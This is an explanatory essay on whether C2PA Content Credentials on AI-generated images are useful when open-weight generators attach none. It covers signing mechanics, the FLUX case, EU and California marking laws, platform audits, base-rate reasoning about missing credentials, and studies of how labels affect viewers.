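# Do C2PA Content Credentials Matter When Open Image Generators Attach None?

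## What a Content Credential records and the case for attaching one

Content Credentials are signed records that accompany a picture, video or other media file and describe how it was made and what happened to it afterwards. An industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the technical standard. Camera makers, publishers of editing software and several of the largest AI companies use it. Adoption is voluntary, which matters more now that anyone with a decent home computer can run an image generator.

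Two people could each make a fake news photograph of the same invented event, a bridge collapsing in a flood. One uses ChatGPT, a hosted service, so the generator runs on the provider's servers and the provider controls the file that comes back. That file carries a Content Credential and an invisible watermark, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The other downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run, and makes a nearly identical picture at home with no credential. A newsroom that checks both files can trace the first to OpenAI but learns nothing about the second. The ChatGPT user could also have deleted the credential before sending the picture out. If someone bent on deceiving can avoid the credential so easily, what does it achieve? Part of the answer lies in its designers' original purpose,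 which was not chiefly to label AI pictures.

### Who writes the standard and who promotes it

Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in November 2019, according to the metadata organisation Dublin Core. Microsoft and the BBC led a parallel effort for news, Project Origin. In February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic formed C2PA to merge the two projects' technical work. C2PA (2021) gave disinformation and online content fraud as the reasons in its founding announcement, which mentions AI only in passing, in a quotation from Microsoft's Eric Horvitz.

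People often use the names C2PA, Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) and Content Credentials interchangeably. C2PA writes the standard; the CAI, still led by Adobe, promotes it and publishes free tools for developers. "Content Credentials" is the public name for the records themselves. According to a guide for publishers from IPTC (2026), the news industry's metadata standards body, C2PA's steering committee included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe by July 2026. Companies that run hosted image generators therefore now help to write the rules. More than 400 other organisations belong to C2PA. In *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the CAI counted over 6,000 members at the turn of the year and argued that the problem of trust in media is older than generative AI.

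### From picture to signed file

When ChatGPT finishes the bridge picture, OpenAI's software assembles a manifest, the signed package of statements that makes up a Content Credential. Each statement is called an *assertion*. The standard defines 20 kinds and allows others, but every manifest must have at least two, as C2PA (2025) explained in a reply to common criticisms. One required assertion is a list of actions, which here contains "created" and a field whose value, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", marks the picture as the output of a generative model. This field is the AI label. The rest of the system exists to protect it and similar statements.

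The other required assertion is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to one exact file. It holds a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's bytes. Changing a single pixel produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that produces the same one. In its guidance for implementers, C2PA recommends the widely used SHA-256 algorithm. It also prefers that the binding list the bytes the hash skips rather than the bytes it covers, because a list of covered bytes would let an attacker add content to the file without changing the hash.

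The software then builds a *claim*, which refers to all the assertions, and signs it. If H is the hash function, f the covered part of the file and A₁ to Aₙ the assertions, the scheme in outline is:

- one of the assertions contains H(f);
- the claim C contains H(A₁), …, H(Aₙ);
- the signature is Sign(k, C), where k is a private key that only the signer holds.

A single signature covers the picture and all its assertions. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and validation fails if the picture or any assertion has changed since signing.

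Anyone can generate a pair of keys, though, so a signature alone does not reveal who made it. To identify the signer, the standard uses certificates like those web browsers use to check websites. A certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular product, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities accepted by validators, the software that reads credentials and checks their signatures. To get a certificate from a listed authority, the maker of a signing product must pass C2PA's conformance program, which began with a soft launch in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The maker signs a legal agreement and documents how the product stores its keys and resists abuse. The certificate then carries one of two assurance levels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the level is a measure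 of confidence that the product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour, so it applies to the product and not to the images it signs.

Certificates expire, so the signer can also obtain a time-stamp from a trusted outside service. The time-stamp shows that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment, and it lets the credential remain valid after the certificate expires. If a camera signs offline, software can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate has not yet expired.

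The newsroom now opens the bridge picture in a validator, which recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to the trust list. C2PA's presentation slides (2024) call a manifest "well-formed" if every byte is intact and the hashes match, and "valid" only if the signer is also on one of the validator's trust lists. A manifest signed with a homemade certificate can therefore be well-formed but not valid. The sample result for an OpenAI image in the company's developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows the state "trusted", the issuer "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", a model name and a time of generation.

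That result does not identify the person who asked for the picture. Under the current rules, tools, not people, sign manifests. A news publisher that wants its name on a photograph adds an identity assertion under a second certificate, using an extension maintained by a separate working group.

### Edits, and manifests that go missing

Suppose the maker of the bridge picture crops it in an editor that supports the standard. The old hash no longer matches the file, so the editor writes a new manifest with a new hash and its own signature. The new manifest contains the action "opened", names the earlier picture as its parent "ingredient", and lists the crop. The old manifest, including its AI label, stays in the file. But the uncropped pixels are usually gone, so nobody can check the old hash against them. Instead, the editor validates the parent when it opens the picture and records the result,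 so later viewers depend on the editor having done this properly.

Editing software that doesn't support Content Credentials either breaks the existing manifest or discards it. If someone then brings the image back into software that does support them, the new signer implicitly vouches for the unrecorded change, according to C2PA's public explainer. This rule is convenient for newsrooms with old equipment, but it also makes trust in the image depend heavily on the last signer's reputation.

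Social media sites routinely resize and recompress pictures, which breaks the hard binding even if the manifest survives. C2PA's remedy is the soft binding, a looser link for finding the manifest again in an online repository. The link can be a watermark, which hides an identifier in the pixels for the validator to look up. It can also be a fingerprint, which software computes from the visible content so that a resized copy gives nearly the same value as the original. C2PA calls a credential with such a link "durable".

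Soft bindings are optional, and they work only if someone stored a copy of the manifest. Unlike hard bindings, they are also probabilistic. IPTC warns that all current algorithms produce false matches and miss real ones, and C2PA wants a person to review the results of any fingerprint search. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Microsoft's researchers judged fingerprints unsuitable for high-confidence public checking because different pictures can produce the same fingerprint and large databases are costly, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026).

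### What a valid credential establishes

A valid credential on the bridge picture shows that the holder of a key that a listed authority certified as OpenAI's signed these statements about this file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. A time-stamp also shows that the signing took place no later than the stamped time.

A valid signature does not establish that the signed statements are true. We believe OpenAI's statement that a model generated the bridge image because OpenAI runs the model and has little reason to lie. The signature shows only that the statement came from OpenAI. C2PA says in its explainer that it does not judge whether provenance data is "true". *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a signature also does not cover events that nobody recorded or show that a scene happened. A genuine, signed photograph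 of an old flood remains valid when someone posts it as yesterday's, because the false caption does not cause a hash mismatch. A viewer who opens the credential may notice the date.

The word "authenticity" in C2PA's name has a technical meaning that differs from the ordinary one. C2PA uses "provenance" to mean a file's history. The glossary of its *Content Credentials* specification defines authenticity as a property consisting of "a set of facts" that can be cryptographically verified as free of tampering. By that definition, the fake bridge image has authenticity when it leaves ChatGPT with its manifest intact. In ordinary speech, an authentic news photograph shows what it purports to show, which the bridge image does not. C2PA's explainer nevertheless describes a badge that signals to users that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". A viewer who hasn't read the glossary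 will probably take the badge to mean more than C2PA's definition allows.

Sources disagree about relying on Content Credentials today for the uses where a signed history would be most valuable. C2PA's explainer includes among its model uses both a photojournalist's pictures and footage of police violence for use in court. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper that summarises a technical study of the specifications, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, and warns that it may mislead people who do so too soon.

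### The case its backers make

The argument for credentials starts from the weakness of the alternative, inspecting a finished picture for signs of AI, though the evidence of that weakness is more mixed than some advocates suggest. Paquin, a member of C2PA's technical working group, considers it practically impossible by now to tell captured media from generated media. Truepic's chief executive went further in the 2021 announcement and called provenance the only viable long-term solution at scale. In April and May 2026, the news-rating company NewsGuard ran 15 authentic photographs of the US–Iran war through five commercial detectors. Three detectors wrongly labeled photographs as AI-generated, with six, three and one errors respectively, and the other two made no mistakes. That is ten wrong answers in 75, and a newsroom would not know in advance which detector to believe. But the sample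 is so small that a detector that wrongly flags one real photograph in ten would still get a perfect score about a fifth of the time. The test also contained no fakes, so it doesn't measure how many the detectors miss.

The backers have a stronger case when they argue that false alarms of this kind hurt honest people. When Senator Mitch McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility in July 2026, users of X called it AI-generated or said that it dated from 2023. Forensics experts found no evidence of AI generation, as McCullough reported in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A time-stamped signature from the camera would have given the office evidence on both points, though it might not have convinced the most determined doubters. Some publishers already want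 this enough to pay for it. France Télévisions, for example, signs its daily news broadcasts.

With a hosted generator, the company is the one that wants to be identified. OpenAI signs the bridge picture because it wants platforms to recognise its output, whatever the user intends. The argument that honest makers want to be identified therefore explains why hosted services attach credentials, but it gives no reason to expect users to keep them.

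The backers also say that a signed history helps viewers judge for themselves. In C2PA's explainer, a man named Bob receives an alarming video, opens its credential, and finds out which organisation published it and whether anyone has altered it since. Most people lack the software to do this. IPTC concedes that viewers do not see credentials by default and need a browser extension or a site such as LinkedIn that shows an icon. However, IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every OpenAI image and video in a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some images from Meta AI, which signals AI origin with a different kind of metadata.

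Finally, the backers present the system as voluntary and as one safeguard among several. There are good reasons to keep it voluntary. A person who films police violence may be in danger if the file identifies them, and Paquin warns that signing everything would have serious implications for privacy. C2PA's explainer acknowledges that credentials are "not a cure-all for misinformation" and places them beside fact-checking, media literacy and forensic detection. An outside survey, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), likewise recommends them alongside watermarks and logging, not as a substitute for either.

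C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that the metadata can be removed ("Yes it can"), then points to soft bindings. IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design", arguing that many tools have legitimate reasons to delete it and that forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control of their files. OpenAI also put a watermark on the bridge picture, which may survive a screenshot even though the manifest does not.

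OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) also acknowledged early on that people "can still create deceptive content without this information", but said they cannot easily fake or alter the information itself. C2PA's *FAQs* make the stronger claim that faking a credential would require breaking current cryptography. That is true of forging OpenAI's signature, but it is too strong as a general claim because, as Paquin points out, an attacker can sign a misleading credential under another name, much as fraudsters register web addresses that resemble a bank's.

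None of these replies applies to the bridge picture made on the home computer. The picture never had a manifest, so a soft binding cannot recover one, and its maker has no need to forge one. For such files Paquin falls back on AI detectors as "a last line of defense", although their errors were the first reason for wanting credentials.

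## Why images made with open models usually carry no credential

The bridge picture made at home has no manifest because image models do not sign anything. An open-weight model is a file of numbers. Software on the user's computer uses those numbers to compute pixels and saves them as an ordinary image. Another program must then add any signature, and whoever controls the computer decides whether to run it.

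### One model, signed and unsigned

FLUX, a family of image models from the German company Black Forest Labs, is a good test case because the company runs the models on its own servers and also lets people download some of them. According to Black Forest Labs' *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, after a model on the company's servers finishes an image, a signing service attaches a signed manifest that records the model and the time. This happens at every FLUX endpoint of the company's API (the interface through which other programs call its models) that returns a final image.

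Black Forest Labs offers its newest open-weight image model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, through that API and as a download. The same 5.6-billion-parameter model should therefore produce a signed image when the company runs it and an unsigned one when a user does. The company's signing system doesn't cover downloaded copies, and the company doesn't let third parties use its certificates. Users who want C2PA signatures on their FLUX images need to run their own signing software and get their own certificate.

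The code for FLUX.2 dev, a previous-generation model that runs on consumer graphics cards, includes "an option" to embed an invisible watermark, and Black Forest Labs (2025) recommended marking the metadata with something like C2PA. The model card, which Unsloth's *FLUX.2-dev* reproduces, contains a sample script for home use that saves the picture as a PNG file without signing or watermarking it. The card makes filters or manual review for harmful content a condition of the licence, but does not require the watermark. Unsloth put up its copy so that people could download the unmodified weights without passing the access gate on the original page.

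### How many generators mark their output

FLUX is not unusual. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They made at least two pictures with each, then searched the files, the documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks. They found marks in 19 systems (38%), but C2PA metadata in only five. The following counts group their results by how each generator reaches its users, and include systems that marked only some of their pictures.

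| Type of generator | Tested | Any mark | C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| App calls another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Model page or small app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App uses someone else's model under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 0 |

The Hugging Face group included model pages for two versions of FLUX and three of Stable Diffusion, an older open family associated with Stability AI. None of the five produced a marked picture, and neither did DreamO, an image-customisation tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. All six ran on servers, where an operator could have added a mark, so we should not expect pictures made on home computers to be marked more often.

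Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had both built an open-source watermarking library into some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect that watermark in many of the systems built on those models. They suggest this is because providers often want to offer customers pictures with no sign of artificial origin. The survey predates the legal duties described below, and several large services have added marks since, so the 38% is a figure for 2025. I would put more weight on the differences between the rows than on the total.

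### Could the download include a signing step?

Black Forest Labs could ship a signing program with the weights and switch it on by default. Many people never change a default, so this would probably label a good number of harmless pictures. But someone who wants an unsigned picture can delete the signing step, because the code is open and the finished pixels are in the computer's memory before signing begins.

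The private key is a harder problem. Each copy of the software needs a key to sign offline, and if all copies share one, somebody will extract it. That person could then sign any file in the company's name, for instance to label a genuine photograph of police violence as FLUX output. The certificate authority would have to revoke the certificate, and every honest user would lose the trusted signature too. The company could instead keep the key on a server and have home copies send in hashes for signing. That would protect the key, but labels could still be false, because the server would sign each hash without any evidence of what produced the picture.

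Users could also sign with certificates they made themselves, but validators would report the signer as untrusted. The conformance program that leads to a certificate on the trust list is meant for product makers and is a lot to ask of a hobbyist.

People who use open models can still label their work. Starling Lab's *Comfy C2PA Signer* (2025) is a free add-on for ComfyUI, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion and similar models. It attaches a manifest to each picture as the program renders it, with the same "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" value that OpenAI uses. It can also record the author, the models and the settings, which is more than Black Forest Labs puts in its own manifests. An illustrator could show this record to a sceptical client. But the add-on labels only the work of people who install it, and the label lasts only if they leave the manifest in place, so Starling Lab goes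 too far in saying that signing at generation prevents synthetic material from entering the historical record unlabelled.

A watermark trained into the weights avoids some of these difficulties, but it is a different instrument from a credential. The developer adjusts the model's own parameters so that the pictures it produces contain a faint, detectable pattern. There is then no separate step to delete and no signing key to steal, and the pattern may survive a screenshot. But a detector that finds the pattern can report only that the picture probably came from a certain model. It cannot supply a signed statement of when someone made the picture or how they edited it, and it cannot show that the file is unchanged. A determined user can also retrain the model until the pattern fades, or simply choose another model. (The optional watermark in the FLUX.2 code is weaker still, because ordinary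 software applies it and a user can leave that software out.)

### What European law asks

Lawmakers in the EU and California have tried to make marking AI output compulsory. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

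Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that open-source systems are not exempt from this duty. But the duty applies only to systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that builds an app on FLUX must therefore mark the images the app generates, while a developer that publishes only the weights need not. Black Forest Labs takes the same view of its open models and tells those who deploy them that they are responsible for any marking duties.

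It isn't always clear who is responsible. Hugging Face, for example, lets visitors try many models on the model's page, and Rijsbosch and colleagues could not say whether Hugging Face or the model's owner would be responsible. The Commission has since written guidelines on Article 50 and approved their content on 20 July 2026. Under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidelines state that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, though it does apply to some systems built on them.

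The Commission also sponsored the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts drafted. It was published on 10 June 2026, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. The code generally requires images to carry both digitally signed metadata, for which a Content Credential is an obvious candidate, and an invisible watermark.

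The code is much less strict with model providers, who may choose whether to sign. It encourages those who sign to build watermarking into the model and supply a detector before release, so that downstream companies can comply more easily. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the first draft would have imposed firm obligations on model providers that signed, and notes that the softer wording fits an article that covers only systems. For open-source releases, signatories need not forbid users from removing metadata markings, as long as the documentation advises against it.

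Bontcheva and colleagues also ran into the shared-key problem. Their code requires signatories to keep private keys confidential except where the setting does not allow it, "for example in a local deployment scenario". The exception covers only secrecy, so a signatory's program on a home computer must still sign its pictures. Anyone who extracts the key could then produce the same signature, so the signature is weak evidence of where a picture came from.

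Rijsbosch and colleagues read the Act as placing no obligations on end users, so it largely does not apply to the maker of the home-made bridge picture. Someone who publishes the picture in a professional capacity may have to disclose that it is a deepfake under Article 50(4), but that rule depends on the person's honesty, much as a voluntary credential does.

### What California asks

California has gone further than the EU in regulating open models. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and at first covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. Downloadable model weights have no obvious count of monthly users, so this threshold could easily have excluded open models. An amending law, SB 1000, removed the threshold on 30 September with immediate effect. The act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly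 accessible in the state, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026).

These providers must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio file their system creates or substantially alters. The disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also follow widely recognised industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A manifest can meet the industry standards requirement, but because anyone can delete it, it would hardly meet the permanence requirement without a watermark.

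All this applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", a phrase the act's definitions do not cover. The publisher of an open model could argue that no mark is permanent once users can edit the code and weights. A regulator could reply that a watermark trained into the weights is feasible and better than nothing. What the act requires of open models depends largely on which reading the courts prefer.

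SB 1000 also covers licensees who disable a model's disclosures. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has done this has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't report back, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General. In June, the industry group TechNet complained that the bill made developers police their customers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The final law does not require developers to monitor anyone. An anonymous person who downloads a model and switches off its watermark is not identifiable, and the provider usually doesn't know about them.

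From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) prohibits sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly making available a generative system that fails to place the required disclosures. SB 1000 left this rule in place. The rule could have a large effect because most people get open models from a few large sites. A site such as Hugging Face will have to decide whether an optional watermark like the one in the FLUX.2 code is enough. If the large sites decide that it isn't, developers will have a strong reason to build marking into the model itself.

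Model-hosting sites face milder penalties than others. Most violations of the act carry a $5,000 penalty. Each day counts as a separate violation for generator companies, large platforms and camera makers, but the daily-counting clause does not mention model-hosting sites.

The same 2025 law also imposes duties on platforms and device makers. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check the files they distribute for standard provenance data and show users what they find. They may not knowingly strip that data where keeping it is technically feasible. This should help the ChatGPT version of the bridge picture keep its label, but it does nothing for a file that never had one. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer in new models a hidden disclosure that records the device and the time, switched on by default. The Assembly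 committee describes the whole scheme as a plan to label generated content "fake" and much real content "real", then display both labels prominently.

Even strict enforcement against model-hosting sites would not remove the copies people already have. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that a developer cannot fully withdraw a model after release, and the company's founders count more than 400 million downloads of open models they have worked on. People can go on making unmarked pictures with those files for as long as they keep them. California's definition covers any site from which a resident can download a model, including foreign sites, but California would struggle to collect a fine from an owner with no business in the state. Users can also pass the weights directly to one another.

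## What a missing credential tells a viewer

The home-made bridge picture reaches the newsroom with no credential, as do nearly all the genuine flood photographs that arrive that day. Critics of C2PA base their argument on this similarity. An editor learns very little from a missing credential, because most honest pictures lack one and, as the two versions of the bridge picture show, a deceiver can easily avoid one. A system that signs only AI images will therefore identify only those whose makers aren't hiding that they used AI.

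In *C2PA only works if everything is signed* (July 2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke calls the standard broadly a good idea but argues that signing only AI images is pointless. A missing signature would mean something only if nearly every camera and phone signed by default and every social network kept the signatures. Goedecke expects that to take many years and probably more regulation. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) reach the same conclusion in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* by asking how to deter people from removing the metadata. A checker would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which is fair only if genuine pictures carry it too.

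Nobody seriously disputes that a deceiver can avoid attaching a credential. The claim that honest pictures usually lack one too needs data, which Goedecke takes from FotoForensics, a site where people upload images for forensic analysis. The site finds credentials in about a dozen pictures a week, or roughly 600 of the 900,000 it processes in a year (0.07%), and nearly all of the pictures with credentials are AI-generated. This sample doesn't represent the whole web, because people upload pictures they already have questions about. Social networks have often stripped the credentials from these pictures before they are uploaded, so the count reflects how many credentials survive, not how many cameras and generators attach.

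IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a similar result from a crawl of mostly news sites, which by July 2026 had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%). OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than anyone else, and four came from IPTC's own website.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what an editor can infer from a missing credential. Suppose 10,000 images are in circulation, of which 9,000 are photographs and 1,000 are generated, and 600 of the generated images come from services that attach credentials. Suppose also that 2% of photographs start out with a credential, and that half of all credentials survive until someone checks the image.

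Then 90 photographs and 300 generated images still have a credential, while 8,910 photographs and 700 generated images have none. The probability that an image with no credential is generated is therefore 700/9,610, or about 7%, down from 10% before the editor checked. So the missing credential makes it slightly more likely that the picture is a real photograph.

The reason is that generators in this example sign far more often than cameras do. In general, let g be the share of all images that are generated, a the share of generated images that still have a credential when someone checks, and p the same share for photographs. The probability that an image without a credential is generated is

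g(1 − a) / [g(1 − a) + (1 − g)(1 − p)].

This is higher than g only when p is higher than a, so a missing credential is grounds for suspicion only if photographs keep credentials more often than generated images do. The table adds a world in which 95% of photographs are signed and 95% of credentials survive, and shows what happens in each world if every generated image loses its credential.

| Invented situation | Photographs without a credential | Generated images without one | Chance that an image without one is generated |
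|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of photographs signed, half of credentials survive | 8,910 | 700 | 7% |
| Same, but every generated image stripped | 8,910 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 95% of photographs signed, 95% of credentials survive | 878 | 430 | 33% |
| Same, but every generated image stripped | 878 | 1,000 | 53% |

The last row supports Goedecke's view that signing has to be nearly universal, and suggests that even nearly universal signing may not be enough. If nine in ten photographs still carried a credential, an editor who rejected every picture without one would be wrong about almost half of them. For 90% of those rejections to be correct, about 99% of photographs would have to arrive with their credentials intact.

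An editor may already doubt the bridge picture because it came from an anonymous account and no other witness has posted anything similar. If a faker would certainly have avoided a credential, its absence multiplies the editor's existing odds of a fake by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of genuine photos that carry one. If p is about 1%, the factor is 1.01, which is too small to help. If p is about 90%, the factor is about ten, which could reasonably change the editor's mind.

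### What platforms keep and what they show

The survival rate of one half was a guess, and it was too high for some routes. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a single video from OpenAI's Sora. The reporters confirmed that the file had a Content Credential, then posted it on eight platforms with default settings. All eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which was in a description they had to click to open and labeled the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI.

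The Post tested only one clip, and the test was rather harsh on Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to label AI images but not video. The Post also found that the version of Sora for software developers attached no credential.

In its first audit of AI labels, in October 2025, the publication Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

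When Indicator repeated its test in March, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether a file was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

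Much of this failure comes from ordinary technical incompatibilities. According to IPTC, Instagram seems to read the older IPTC metadata field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Pinterest reads both, but it missed Google's manifests because Google uses a more complex form of the C2PA data than OpenAI does. Engineers can fix problems like these, and California's law will soon give large platforms a reason to do so.

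A platform can read a manifest, show a label and then discard the manifest, so its own users learn the image's origin but anyone who downloads the file does not. It can also read the manifest and show nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms use the data internally without displaying it. So a picture with no label on Instagram may have had a credential when its maker uploaded it, and viewers have no way to find out.

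The simplest reply to the critics is that many people never strip credentials, which is surely right. In the audits, Indicator's testers left credentials in place too, and the best platforms labeled two thirds of their posts. But when a platform strips every upload, honest users lose their credentials along with dishonest ones, so the strength of this reply depends on the platform.

Defenders can also say that a credential is useful when it survives, whatever its absence means. In the first row of the table, 300 generated images can still be identified, and the people who made them may not be the ones who mislead others. Someone might generate the bridge collapse as an illustration, and a stranger might then repost it, believing it is real. A label that stays with the file could prevent the stranger's mistake, or at least alert people who see the repost. Goedecke's "pointless" is too strong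 for cases like this.

YouTube already gives weight to surviving credentials. In May 2026 it announced that it would automatically label videos that make significant use of AI. Creators can dispute a label they think is wrong unless C2PA metadata confirms that AI generated the whole video, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*.

A surviving credential can also mislead viewers. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the Microsoft report, describes an attacker who uses an AI editor to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The editor accurately records that it used AI. If a platform reduces that record to a bare AI label, viewers will dismiss a real event as fake. The report proposes showing which part of the picture changed, along with a thumbnail of the original, which requires the platform to keep the full manifest.

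### Recovering a lost credential

C2PA's own remedy for stripped credentials is the soft binding. OpenAI offers a good test of it because the company now puts both a manifest and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, on every image from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API. Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's checking page, which looks for either mark and attributes the image to OpenAI if it finds one.

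This recovers the most important fact about the ChatGPT bridge picture, that a model made it, but not necessarily the rest of the manifest, such as the time of generation. A negative result is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that an image with no signal could still have come from its tools, because someone may have stripped the metadata and degraded the watermark, or the image may predate both marks. The tool checks only for OpenAI's marks, so it will find nothing in either the home-made bridge picture or a genuine photograph.

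Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* examines 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints to assess how far anyone should trust a recovered credential. Confidence is high only when the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches, or when a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. If the watermark is there but the hash differs, the picture has been altered and confidence is low.

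That limit is severe because a screenshot or a social network's recompression changes the hash. Software can still use the soft binding to find the old manifest, but nobody can be sure that the picture is otherwise unchanged since OpenAI signed it. The researchers suggest that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic specialists. A platform that followed this suggestion would show no recovered label for most screenshots of the ChatGPT picture. This seems too cautious if viewers only want to know whether AI was used to make or edit the image, since a watermark can be decent evidence of that even after a crop. It makes more sense if viewers might take the label as a guarantee of the whole picture.

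The watermark can also contradict the manifest. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) made 500 images with an open model, Stable Diffusion XL, and added an invisible watermark from Meta. They then attached correctly signed manifests that recorded an edit but did not mention AI, an omission that C2PA's specification permits, according to the paper. The manifest check and the watermark check each passed on its own. The public site for checking Content Credentials presented such an image as human-edited, and warned only that it did not recognise the signer.

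An editor can't infer much from a missing AI statement inside a valid credential either. The remedy is to check both the credential and the watermark and compare the results. When Nemecek and colleagues did this, they correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including versions they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The perfect score reflects favourable conditions. The researchers looked for a single robust watermark that they had embedded themselves, and they signed the credentials with a certificate they had made. A weaker watermark might have been lost, leaving only the misleading manifest. The result still shows that a joint check is easy to build, and the researchers knew of no deployed service that had one.

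Microsoft's researchers fall back on AI detectors for pictures that never had either mark. They speculate that a good proprietary detector could be about 95% accurate on known generators if nobody has tried to fool it. If its error rate were the same for both kinds of image, such a detector would flag 665 of the 700 generated images and about 446 of the 8,910 photographs in the first row of the table. About 60% of the flagged pictures would be generated. A flag is therefore far more informative than a missing credential, but it isn't enough evidence for an editor to publish an accusation.

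Instead of judging single pictures, Susser and colleagues would use watermarks to estimate how much synthetic material a platform contains, much as epidemiologists test wastewater. A platform can tolerate more error in that estimate than in an accusation that a particular picture is synthetic. The estimate would be a minimum because it would still miss unmarked output from open models.

### How people read unlabelled pictures

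Several experiments have tested whether labelling some AI images makes people trust unlabelled ones more. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mocked-up posts, six with AI images and six with news photographs, and asked whether each event had really happened. One group saw no labels, and the others saw labels on three of the six AI images.

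The labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled images by about 0.06. The rise was clear only for real photographs. For unlabelled AI images, which matter most here, it was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the study was too small to show whether the effect differed between the two kinds of image.

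The size of this spillover varies between experiments. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 respondents in total, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. It attributes this to two reactions that cancelled out: people took the missing label as a sign of human origin, but seeing labels also made them more suspicious of everything. If so, the balance could differ between audiences or change as people get used to labels.

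It is reasonable to trust unlabelled pictures slightly more, since in the first row of the table an image without a credential is a little more likely to be a photograph. But that is an average over all generated images, and nearly all the deliberately disguised ones will be unlabelled. A viewer who trusts unlabelled pictures slightly more will be right about most pictures but may still be fooled by disguised ones such as the bridge.

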